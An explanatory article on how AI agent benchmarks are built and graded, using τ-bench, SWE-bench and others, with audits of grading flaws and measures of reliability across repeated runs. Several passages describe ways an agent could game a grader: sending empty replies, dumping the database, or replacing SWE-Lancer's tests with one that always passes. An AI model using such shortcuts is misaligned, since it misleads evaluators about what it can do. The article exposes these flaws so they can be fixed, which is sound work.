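# How benchmarks for AI agents differ from tests of a single model, and who can be trusted to set them

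## What is an agent benchmark, and how does it differ from a test of a single model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring them, used to compare AI systems. Until about 2023, the problems for language models were mostly questions, and a model's score was the share of its answers that matched an answer key. An agent benchmark consists of jobs, such as repairing a fault in a software project or changing a flight booking. The AI system usually takes many steps and uses tools such as a search function or a command line, and its score depends on what it gets done.

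Agent benchmark scores now make up much of the comparison tables that AI companies publish with a new model. One worked example can introduce most of the terms needed to understand these scores.

### A flight change, step by step

The AI company Sierra built τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, for "tool-agent-user") to test customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer who holds a basic economy ticket and wants a different flight.

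A model is a trained AI system that takes in text or images and produces output. On its own, it can write a request to open a booking but cannot open it. The harness, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the software that shows the model its task, gives it tools, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. When the model writes the name of a look-up function and a booking number, the harness runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input. The model and harness together make up the agent, which acts over many steps towards a goal. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, and divide the harness's work into six duties: presenting observations, choosing what goes into the model's limited input, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state and checking results. Under their definition, the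 loop makes the system an agent because the system acts, takes in the result and adjusts its next step, so a script that runs the same commands whatever the result does not qualify.

The environment is the computer system, website, database or game in which the agent acts during a test. Here it is a fictional airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent uses 13 functions to interact with it, six of which can change the records. A separate language model plays the customer, following a private instruction about who the customer is and what they want. The task consists of that instruction and a record of the correct changes to the database. The agent can't see either of these, but it gets the airline's rulebook and the customer's messages.

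In a good attempt, the agent typically asks for the customer's ID and reservation number, looks up the booking and finds a basic economy ticket. The rulebook forbids changing the flights on such a ticket but allows the customer to cancel it within 24 hours of booking (or later, if the airline cancelled the flight or the customer's insurance applies). So the agent declines the change and offers to cancel and rebook. It lists the details, waits for a "yes", cancels the old reservation, finds a flight and books it. The cancellation and the new booking alter the database. Yao and colleagues left several of the airline's rules out of the booking software's functions, so a careless agent can change a basic economy flight and the database will record it. The episode ends when the customer has no more to ask, or when the agent reaches its limit of 30 actions.

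The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent did the task. In τ-bench it is a short program that checks whether the final database is identical to the correct one and whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the program multiplies the two scores, so there is no partial credit. One attempt by one agent at one task is a run (or "rollout"), and the log is the record of everything the agent did in it. Most of the log has no effect on the score. An agent that cancelled the ticket without waiting for the "yes" would break the airline's rules and could still get a 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

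### The same rule as an exam question

The rule can also be tested with a multiple-choice question. A customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move to a later flight. Should the agent (A) make the change, (B) make it for a fee, (C) decline, or (D) ask for the customer's membership tier? The correct answer is C, and the test ends once the model writes one letter. A single-model benchmark is a large set of such questions, each with a known answer, and the model answers each question once.

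Answering questions correctly is only part of what an agent must do to complete a task. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs of GPT-4o, the strongest model in their 2024 tests, on tasks from an online shop. In a quarter of them, the agent misunderstood or ignored a rule, which is the sort of mistake an exam question might catch. In more than half, it got details wrong, for example by choosing the right function but entering the wrong item, or by telling the customer a wrong price. In the rest, it completed only part of a longer request.

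The most obvious difference is that agent tasks take more steps. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes τ-Banking, a later addition to the same family that simulates a bank's support desk. Its tasks require 9.5 tool calls on average and 33 at most. The agent also has to discover some of its tools, because 51 functions appear only in a library of 698 support documents. The best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks. When the researchers gave agents exactly the right documents, the best score rose to just under 40%, so search accounts for only part of the difficulty.

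An agent's actions also change its environment, so an early mistake can make the rest of the task impossible. On an exam, the questions stay the same whatever the model answers, and a wrong answer loses only the marks for that question. In one of τ-bench's shop tasks, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to include both items in a single exchange. GPT-4o exchanged one of them straight away and could no longer complete the task correctly.

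Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Terminal Agents* about agents that work at a command line. Files and programs persist from one step to the next, so good work accumulates and mistakes can spread. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't fix its mistakes will finish a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a thirty-step task about 21% of the time. Real agents can often notice an error and undo it, so this calculation underestimates how often they succeed. Bin and colleagues count recovery among the seven skills of a terminal agent, but a test that takes one answer per question gives a model no chance to show it.

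An agent can complete a task correctly through many different conversations, whereas a multiple-choice question has one right letter. The agent can ask for the booking number before or after the name, and look at two flights or ten. τ-bench's grader therefore ignores the steps the agent took and checks the final state of the database, which works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. Ensuring this takes work. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the ones it rarely or never solved, in case the instructions were at fault.

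Both the agent's wording and the customer's vary by chance. With the same instructions and starting database, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in an average run, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%. Models can give different answers to an exam question too, but a stray answer there cannot change the rest of the test.

Agent benchmarks also cost money to run. In 2024, one shop task cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. About 96% of the agent's cost came from reading, mostly the rulebook and tool descriptions. Newer tasks can cost far more. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from Cognition, at its "High" effort setting. At "Max", it cost an average of $44.70 and scored lower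 than at a cheaper setting. These costs, and the work of writing tasks, help keep agent benchmarks small. The airline part of τ-bench, for example, has 50 tasks.

### From MMLU to agent tasks

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, dates from 2020 and was widely quoted for some years. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval of short programming exercises. Guo and colleagues note that the leading models now score so close to full marks on these tests that the results hardly distinguish them. Test questions or answers may also have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Some researchers responded with harder questions, the best-known example being Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025. Others developed a different kind of test, including WebArena, SWE-bench and GAIA in 2023, OSWorld and τ-bench in 2024, and later Terminal-Bench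 and ARC-AGI-3.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Repairs a fault in a real open-source Python project | The project's tests pass, including those that passed before the repair |
| τ-bench and successors (τ²-bench, τ³-Bench) | Serves a simulated customer of an airline, shop, phone company or bank under the company's rules | The records end in the correct state; some tasks also require certain facts in the agent's messages |
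| WebArena | Runs errands on working copies of websites, such as a shop or a forum | The site ends in the right state, or the agent's answer is right |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer through screen, mouse and keyboard | A script finds the right files, settings or documents at the end |
| GAIA | Answers questions that call for web searches, files and calculation | A short final answer matches the key |
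| Terminal-Bench | Works at a command line, for example to set up software | Tests on the final state of the machine pass |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Plays games it has never met and has to work out the rules | The agent completes levels, with more credit for learning efficiently |

Several of these benchmarks are also becoming less useful. People who quote SWE-bench usually mean SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on it in June 2026. OpenAI published that selection in 2024 and has since abandoned it. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro. The page *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, now carries the label "Flawed". Scores on Pro are also approaching the maximum,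 with Mythos 5 at 80.3% in June.

In the same June table, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired edition of OSWorld, is 85.4%, and the best on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 88%. Scores on newer editions are lower. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, puts Claude Opus 5 at the top of Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 43.5%. The software company Vellum reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0 under strict marking, and warns against comparing this score with earlier OSWorld results because the task files have changed. Of these benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 leaves the most room for improvement. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it, in a test that cost $20,700, and the next-best model scored 7.8%.

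The original τ-bench tasks leave agents little room to improve. In *J-tau*, which introduces a Japanese version of the test, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) also re-ran the English version on eleven models with corrected scoring. The best results were 87% on the airline tasks, 89% on the shop tasks and 98.5% on the phone company tasks, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them. The researchers judged about a tenth of the airline and shop tasks to be unsolvable or a matter of luck, so the high 80s may be about the most an agent can score on those through skill. The test's successors are still in use. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a study of a training method, uses τ²-bench, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), on how to judge tests of conversational agents, uses τ³-Bench.

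WebArena and GAIA are less prominent than they were, and R&D World's table includes neither. Researchers still build on GAIA, and Yano and colleagues cite a multilingual adaptation from 2026. In June 2026, Guo and colleagues described agent benchmarks in general, including WebArena and SWE-bench, as far from solved. That is true of the newest editions but no longer of SWE-bench Verified. Anyone quoting a score needs to give the edition, because 88% and 43.5% were both leading results in 2026 on different editions of Terminal-Bench.

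### A question set that agents take

Humanity's Last Exam, which looks like a single-model benchmark, is now run both with and without tools. It has 2,500 questions from mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities, each with a known answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made it with the data company Scale AI. Vellum gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without them.

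*Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests, gives an example of what "with tools" can involve. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could search the web, fetch pages and run code. Every 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the harness condensed the working text so that the model could continue, up to 3 million tokens in all. A model working this way is an agent by any of the definitions above. To guard against cheating, the harness blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and another model checked the logs for signs that the agent had looked up the answers. Any answers it had looked up were counted as wrong.

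Tools raised Mythos Preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 56.8% to 64.7%. For GPT-5.5, R&D World lists 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them. Luck can easily move a score by a point on 2,500 questions, so gains of eight and eleven points reflect a real difference between taking the exam with tools and without them. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* ranks results with tools separately. The company complains that other leaderboards leave tools out and that people are confused about which score is the record.

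Whether a benchmark tests an agent or a single model depends on how someone runs it as well as what it asks. When a model can use tools, Humanity's Last Exam is hard to distinguish from GAIA, which nearly everyone counts as an agent benchmark: in both, the model reads a question, searches and calculates, and gives a short answer. A model can also take a SWE-bench task as if it were an exam question, reading the fault report and some of the code and writing one repair without ever running it. Bin and colleagues exclude programs of that kind from their definition of a terminal agent, because no feedback shapes a later step. Agents' scores also vary with how the test is run. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents shared the work.

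## How are multi-step tasks graded, and how does grading go wrong?

After a run, a grader scores what the agent left behind, which may be a message, edited files, a changed database or the log. Agent benchmarks mostly do this by comparing text with an answer key, running software tests, comparing the final state of the environment with the correct one, using another model as a judge, or applying a rubric, which is a list of criteria for good work on that task.

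*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions a benchmark must meet for its scores to measure ability. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if, and only if, the agent completed the task. Each condition can fail in two ways. A task may have a shortcut that lets an agent succeed without the ability, or it may be impossible even for an agent that has it. A grader may pass bad work or fail good work.

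### Matching text

The simplest grader compares the agent's final answer with a key. If the key reads "17 March" and the agent writes "March 17th", a program that requires identical text marks the correct answer as wrong. Benchmark makers can list the equivalent forms, ignore surrounding words, or tell the agent which format to use. If they leave the format unstated, scores fall for reasons unrelated to ability. Zhu and colleagues cite Kydlíček and Gandenberger, who found that hidden assumptions about format understated performance by 5.3%.

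A looser program checks only whether the key appears somewhere in the reply. τ-bench checks its agents' messages this way. In one of its shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the customer will choose whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. To succeed, an agent must return the bottle and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. Under Yao and colleagues' scoring rule, an agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one amount gets 1 for the database and 0 for the messages, so 0 overall.

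This kind of program ignores the words around the key. If the key is "refundable", it accepts the reply "your ticket is not refundable". An agent can also pass by listing every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that in 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its shop tasks, the key is text taken directly from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes.

### Running software tests

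Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They began with about 90,000 changes that programmers had proposed, and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported fault and also altered the project's tests, which suggested that the programmer had written a test for the repair. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent gets the fault report and the project as it stood before the repair, typically thousands of files. Its repair must pass the tests that the human repair made pass, as well as others (a median of 51) that check whether the rest of the software still works.

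One task comes from Sphinx, a program that turns the notes programmers write in their code into formatted manuals. A user reported that Sphinx wrongly formatted sections headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on, pointed to the suspect code, and included an example that reproduced the fault. Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such repairs, this report and the full text of the files changed in the human repair, 1,558 lines in all. SWE-Llama wrote its repair in one go without running anything, so it was not working as an agent, but an agent's repair is graded the same way.

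The human repair checks the setting before choosing a format. SWE-Llama edited the right function but left out this check, so the function behaved as if the setting were always on. The grader applied SWE-Llama's repair to a copy of the project and ran the tests. One test produces documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. The text didn't match, so the test failed and the task counted as unsolved, even though the repair may well have fixed the fault the user had reported.

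In this case a test happened to cover what SWE-Llama had missed. In about 60% of SWE-bench tasks, the human repair changes only one test from failing to passing. The projects' contributors wrote these tests to confirm their own repairs and had no reason to anticipate every wrong one. Yu and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that agents could pass without a correct repair on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect, presumably because neighbouring agents' scores were so close that a few tasks could reorder them.

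Tests can also be too strict. If a test requires a particular error message that the fault report never mentions, a sound repair with different wording will fail. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests and vague fault reports among the problems that led OpenAI to make the Verified selection. Even good tests miss much of what programmers care about. Jimenez and colleagues warned that models' code is often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code that does the same job.

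A benchmark can generate random inputs, instead of using tests written one by one, and check whether the agent's program gives the same outputs as a correct one. Programmers call this fuzz testing, and it works only if the inputs could expose a mistake. For example, many AI programs use an operation called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the agent had to write ReLU and all the random inputs were negative, a program that always returned zero would pass every test.

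KernelBench uses fuzz testing to grade kernels, which are small, fast programs for graphics chips. Its test generator varied the numbers in the inputs but not their dimensions or memory layout, so a kernel that would fail on other dimensions could still pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels published by Lange and colleagues and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

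SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, grades agents with end-to-end tests, which simulate a user's whole workflow. The agents had access to the test files. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

### Comparing the final state: an airline request

The flight change in τ-bench shows how strict a comparison of final states can be. In the airline's rulebook, the time is always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Suppose the customer booked the basic economy ticket that morning. The agent can then cancel and rebook under the 24-hour rule, so the correct changes are one cancellation and one new booking. Every detail of the new booking has to be right, including the flights, cabin, passengers, payment and bags.

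Say the customer is a silver member who rebooks in economy with three checked bags. Silver members get two free bags in economy and pay $50 for each extra one, so the agent has to enter one paid bag. The booking function doesn't check this number. An agent that mistakes the customer for a regular member, who would get one free bag, will enter two. The final database then differs from the correct one, and the agent scores 0, the same score it would get for cancelling another passenger's trip.

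A task may also have a second correct final state that its author overlooked. Under τ-bench's rules, a customer with a basic economy ticket can pay to upgrade to a higher cabin on the same flights, and customers in higher cabins can change their flights. Read literally, these rules would let an agent upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. If the task's author expected a refusal, an agent that did this would score 0 even though it followed the rules and gave the customer what they wanted. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark makers to accept every final state that a successful agent could reach.

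Now suppose the customer booked a week ago, has no insurance and refuses to pay for an upgrade. If the airline hasn't cancelled the flight, the rules forbid a cancellation too, and the agent should decline. The correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that reads the rules, looks up the booking and refuses will leave the database unchanged, but so will an agent that does nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, the customer asks for something impossible. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that sends only empty replies would therefore score 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35.2% GPT-4o scored in the 2024 tests. If the do-nothing agent also printed out the database, it would score 40%.

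This flaw violates task validity because an agent can pass without knowing anything about airline tickets. Zhu and colleagues also consider it a failure of outcome validity because the grader accepts a final state that takes no effort to reach.

When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's rulebook from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, far below the 38% it would have earned by doing nothing. Without the rules, it presumably granted many requests that it should have refused. In the shop, removing the rules lowered its score by only 4.4 points. Yao and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o's successes there came mostly from common sense, so a good score on the shop tasks is weak evidence that an agent follows rules.

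State comparison can also understate an agent's ability. Some of OSWorld's tasks for the Chrome browser use live websites, and its grading scripts find the relevant parts of a page by labels in the page's code. After the benchmark came out, several sites changed their layouts, addresses or functions, which broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score on these tasks by 28 percentage points, the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could lower it. A benchmark can avoid this problem by using frozen copies of websites, as WebArena does, but the copies become less like the real web every year.

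### Grading the steps as well as the result

An agent can also reach a correct result by a method that would fail elsewhere. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from the AI platform Hugging Face, gives an example from materials science. The agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a spectrum of graphene, a form of carbon, and report a ratio that indicates how many defects the material has. A script that skipped the fitting and read off the peak heights got the right ratio in all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so the evaluation now also checks the fitted values for each peak.

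Reading the logs can also show why an agent failed. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 runs on these tasks. It fitted the curves wrongly in only two of them, and in the other 11 there was no results file. Without the logs, the failures might have suggested that it couldn't fit the curves.

Sometimes the steps are part of the task. In τ-bench, for example, the airline's policy requires an agent to get a "yes" from the customer before a cancellation. Yao and colleagues suggested having a language model check that agents follow such rules. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks, includes checks of the logs for forbidden actions.

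The usual objection to grading steps is that good agents take different routes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) introduces TAE-Bench, which tries to allow for this. For each of its 191 tasks, people drew up a graph of all the evidence an agent might legitimately need. The grader compares the agent's tool calls with the graph, and credits the calls that obtained evidence and the preparatory calls that made this possible. It reports whether the answer was right, how many of the agent's calls were useful, and what resources the agent used. The step scores can be unfair if a graph is incomplete, because an agent's calls will look wasteful if it finds a good route that nobody foresaw.

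### Models as judges

A program can check whether a file exists, but it can't easily tell whether a report is well argued. People can, but they are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The judge reads the task, the agent's work and some instructions, then gives a verdict.

Suppose an agent has to find a phone number on a website that doesn't list one. The right answer is that the number isn't available, which can be worded in many ways. WebArena uses a model to grade such tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that the model accepted an empty reply as correct, so an agent that did nothing could pass. This flaw and loose text matching together inflated WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

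Zhu and colleagues criticised WebArena for relying on a judge without measuring its accuracy or consistency. They ask benchmark makers for evidence that a judge agrees with people, gives consistent verdicts, and can't be swayed by text an agent writes to influence it. Comparing a judge with people requires reliable human verdicts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used verdicts from hired annotators and a separate internal group, who worked independently of each other to decide whether each piece of agents' work met a given criterion. Every disagreement was re-examined before the labels were final, and other researchers can use those labels to test a model judge.

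Grading also depends on what evidence the judge has. If it has only the agent's final message, an agent that writes "I have updated the spreadsheet" may get credit for a file it never opened. *Claw-Eval* bases its verdicts on the log of the run, records from the services the agent used, and snapshots of the environment, not the agent's own account. It uses fixed programs for objective questions, such as whether the agent called a service with the right details, and a model judge for open-ended ones. It also stores the evidence for each verdict so that a person can check it later.

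The judge needs certain skills too, since it can't confirm a total in a spreadsheet it can't open. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) uses a language model to list one to three skills a judge would need for each criterion. A benchmark maker can use such a list to see which criteria a given judge is likely to get wrong.

### Rubrics and partial credit

Two excellent reports on the same subject may share hardly a sentence, so a single answer key can't be used to grade both. Instead, experts list what a good result should contain, and the grader considers each criterion separately. For a comparison of three mortgages, one criterion might be that the report gives the total cost of each loan, and another that it warns about early repayment fees.

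*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research everyday and professional questions, has 4,014 criteria, or about 20 per task. The grader marks each one pass or fail, and each has a weight that reflects its importance. About 40% of the criteria name a particular figure, event or document, which gives the grader something definite to look for. For requests with many good answers, such as a request for a recommendation, the criteria cover whether the report respects the user's constraints and compares the options in depth.

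τ-bench and SWE-bench give no partial credit, which makes sense for jobs that are useless when half done. An airline passenger whose agent cancelled the old flight and forgot to book the new one is worse off than before. But on a long task, a pass/fail score can't distinguish an agent that got nearly everything right from one that never started. Rubrics can, although they may be too generous. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which uses rubrics to judge software repairs, gives each criterion a weight *w* of 3 for "must-have", 2 for "important" or 1 for "nice-to-have". A model judge then gives it a score *s* of 1 or 0. One natural way of combining the verdicts is the weighted share:

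score = (sum of *w* × *s*) ÷ (sum of *w*)

Suppose a rubric has one must-have criterion with a weight of 3, and two important criteria and one nice-to-have with a combined weight of 5. A repair that fails only the must-have criterion scores 5/8, or about 63%, even though it lacks something the rubric classes as essential.

One remedy is to check the essentials before grading. *FigmaEval* (2026), which tests agents on interface design, first uses a program to check that a design has the right number of screens and that none is blank. The grader then applies 22 criteria worth up to 53 points in all. The criteria have no explicit weights, but the organisation of information still counts for more (15 points) than the quality of the deliverable (four). A design that fails the first check goes back for correction or another attempt instead of scoring zero, so the score doesn't reflect how often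 an agent produces a blank screen.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) combines yes-or-no checks specific to each task with five general criteria that an expert scores from 0 to 3. A formula turns the two sets of results into one score out of 100. The graders were former consultants from large firms, which is a strength of the benchmark. But only one of them graded each answer, so we can't tell from the scores how closely two experts would have agreed.

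Writing good grading criteria is hard even for experts. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 specialists reviewed 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, or roughly one for every eight. Overlapping criteria, for instance, reward or punish the same thing twice. Expert feedback informed 394 of the 406 tasks in the final benchmark, but the team adapted tasks and criteria after that review, and no human reviewed them again.

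Benchmark makers can also test a rubric before they use it. In *FinProBench* (2026), which covers financial work, graders apply each rubric to pieces of known quality, such as an expert's report and a model's weaker version, to see whether the scores reflect the difference. Two graders also score the same piece separately, since a large gap between their scores suggests that the rubric's wording is ambiguous.

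*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026) organises current practice around four choices: "Evaluation Surface, Verification Mechanism, Scoring Semantics, and Criterion Origin". These are, in order, what the grader examines, how it checks this, how a verdict becomes points, and where the criterion came from. Steunebrink treats the choices as independent, which is useful because a phrase like "expert rubric" can make it unclear who wrote the criteria and who applied them. Experts wrote the criteria in *LifeSearch*. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an AI agent writes the criteria after exploring the software project, and a model applies them. In the consulting benchmark, experts write the criteria and do the scoring.

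Steunebrink also recommends rules for fairness, pilot studies with human judges, and control submissions, which are test entries used to check whether the grader scores properly. An empty reply is about the simplest control, and it would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks before publication. The recommendations also include reporting diagnostic results as well as an average. Rubrics are well suited to this. For example, two design agents might both score 60% on *FigmaEval*, with one losing most of its points on aesthetics and the other on usability.

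### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues found the flaws in τ-bench, KernelBench and OSWorld during a broader audit. They surveyed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on these benchmarks, earlier reports of problems and their own experience. The checklist has 10 checks on the tasks, 20 on the grading and 13 on the reporting.

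Under the checklist, benchmark makers should tell the agent which versions of its tools to use, keep the answers out of its reach, and clear away everything from one task before the next begins. In KernelBench, correct answers were once left in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Benchmark makers should also provide a program that solves each task automatically, to prove that a solution exists, and look into odd results in trial runs. If good agents always fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

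The team then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The reporting criteria include measures of statistical significance, estimates of how much any known flaw affects the scores, and comparisons with simple baselines. Eight benchmarks were published with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

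These counts show that flaws are common, but they include any flawed benchmark, whether the flaw shifts scores by two points or by a hundred. The measured effects are more informative. They range from a few per cent on WebArena to 100% on SWE-Lancer, where an agent could get a perfect score without doing any work. Some flaws raise scores and others lower them.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026), a separate audit, supports the finding on reporting. Ghaderi scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how fully it described the way its tests were run. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question sets averaged 0.66. None of the eight described its test environment fully enough for another team to be sure of rebuilding it exactly. The averages are rough because Ghaderi did all the scoring alone and in one pass, but the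 gap between them is wide.

### Repairs

Some repairs happen before a benchmark comes out. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs on τ-bench's shop tasks, traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, and corrected the instructions. Zhu and colleagues likewise used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. Yuxuan Zhu and Antony Kellermann, who both worked on the checklist, had also helped build CVE-Bench.

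A team that applied a checklist to CVE-Bench found two main faults in its grading. One check treated signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack had worked. Another reported success when an agent reached a certain server by a route that involved no attack. The team discovered the second fault because agents kept passing that check in trial runs, and success rates fell by 10% once the team closed the route. Overall, the team calculated that using the checklist reduced CVE-Bench's overestimate of agents' abilities by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed this.

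Zhu and colleagues caution that their findings describe the benchmarks at the time, and some, such as OSWorld, now have repaired versions. Yu and colleagues found weak tests in SWE-bench Verified even though OpenAI's human reviewers had already screened its tasks.

When Yano and colleagues re-ran τ-bench's airline tasks with corrected scoring, the best score was 87%. If 38% of the tasks still called for a refusal, an agent with that score must have completed at least 79% of the others, so doing nothing can't account for most of its success. But an agent that scored 40% could have earned nearly all of its score by doing nothing, and readers couldn't tell from the score alone.

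## How are repeated runs, long tasks and costs counted?

Even when the grader is right, one run is weak evidence of how an agent will do on the same task next time. An agent that passes once may have had a 95% chance of passing or a 30% chance. Averaging over many tasks helps, but agent benchmarks are small. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks. If an agent has a 60% chance of passing each one, its score from one run per task has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so it could easily score 54% the first time it is tested and 66% the second.

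The average also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. One agent might always complete the same half of the tasks and never the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both would score about 50%, but a company could rely only on the first agent, and only for the tasks it always completes.

### At least one success, or success every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench.

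To estimate either one, a tester runs the agent n times on a task, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n runs. Of these, C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs at a task and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 44 include at least one success, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%. Both runs succeed in 28 pairs, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. The tester could instead take 80% as the agent's true chance of success and square it, which gives 64%. On average this shortcut overstates pass^k, because a lucky set of runs raises the square by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The benchmark's overall figure averages the estimates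 for all its tasks.

The gap between the two measures can grow quickly with the number of runs. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.2⁸, which is above 99.999%, and a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, which is about 17%. Both measures are 50% for the steady agent, while the erratic one has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%.

pass@k suits work where someone can check the results cheaply and keep a good one. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can ask for eight repairs and use whichever passes. Someone trying to break into a network also needs only one success, so pass@k is the better guide to that danger. Without a way to check, it flatters the agent, because the user has eight answers and doesn't know which is right.

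pass^k suits work where every run affects somebody. If eight customers ask an airline for the same change, pass^8 is the chance that all eight get it. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, and still be unacceptable on its own.

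### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

The pass^k measure mixes reliability with ability, because it goes up whenever an agent gets more tasks right. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate the two. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power and the car industry judge whether a system is dependable, and drew up twelve measures under four headings.

| Heading | What the researchers measured | How |
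|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, the mix of actions, their order and the resources used stay the same | They ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults in its tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | They divided the score under each change by the normal score, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds, and a combined score | They asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
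| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are | A language model looked for violations in the logs |

The formula for consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails everything therefore scores a perfect 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Five runs are also rather few, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0 through luck alone.

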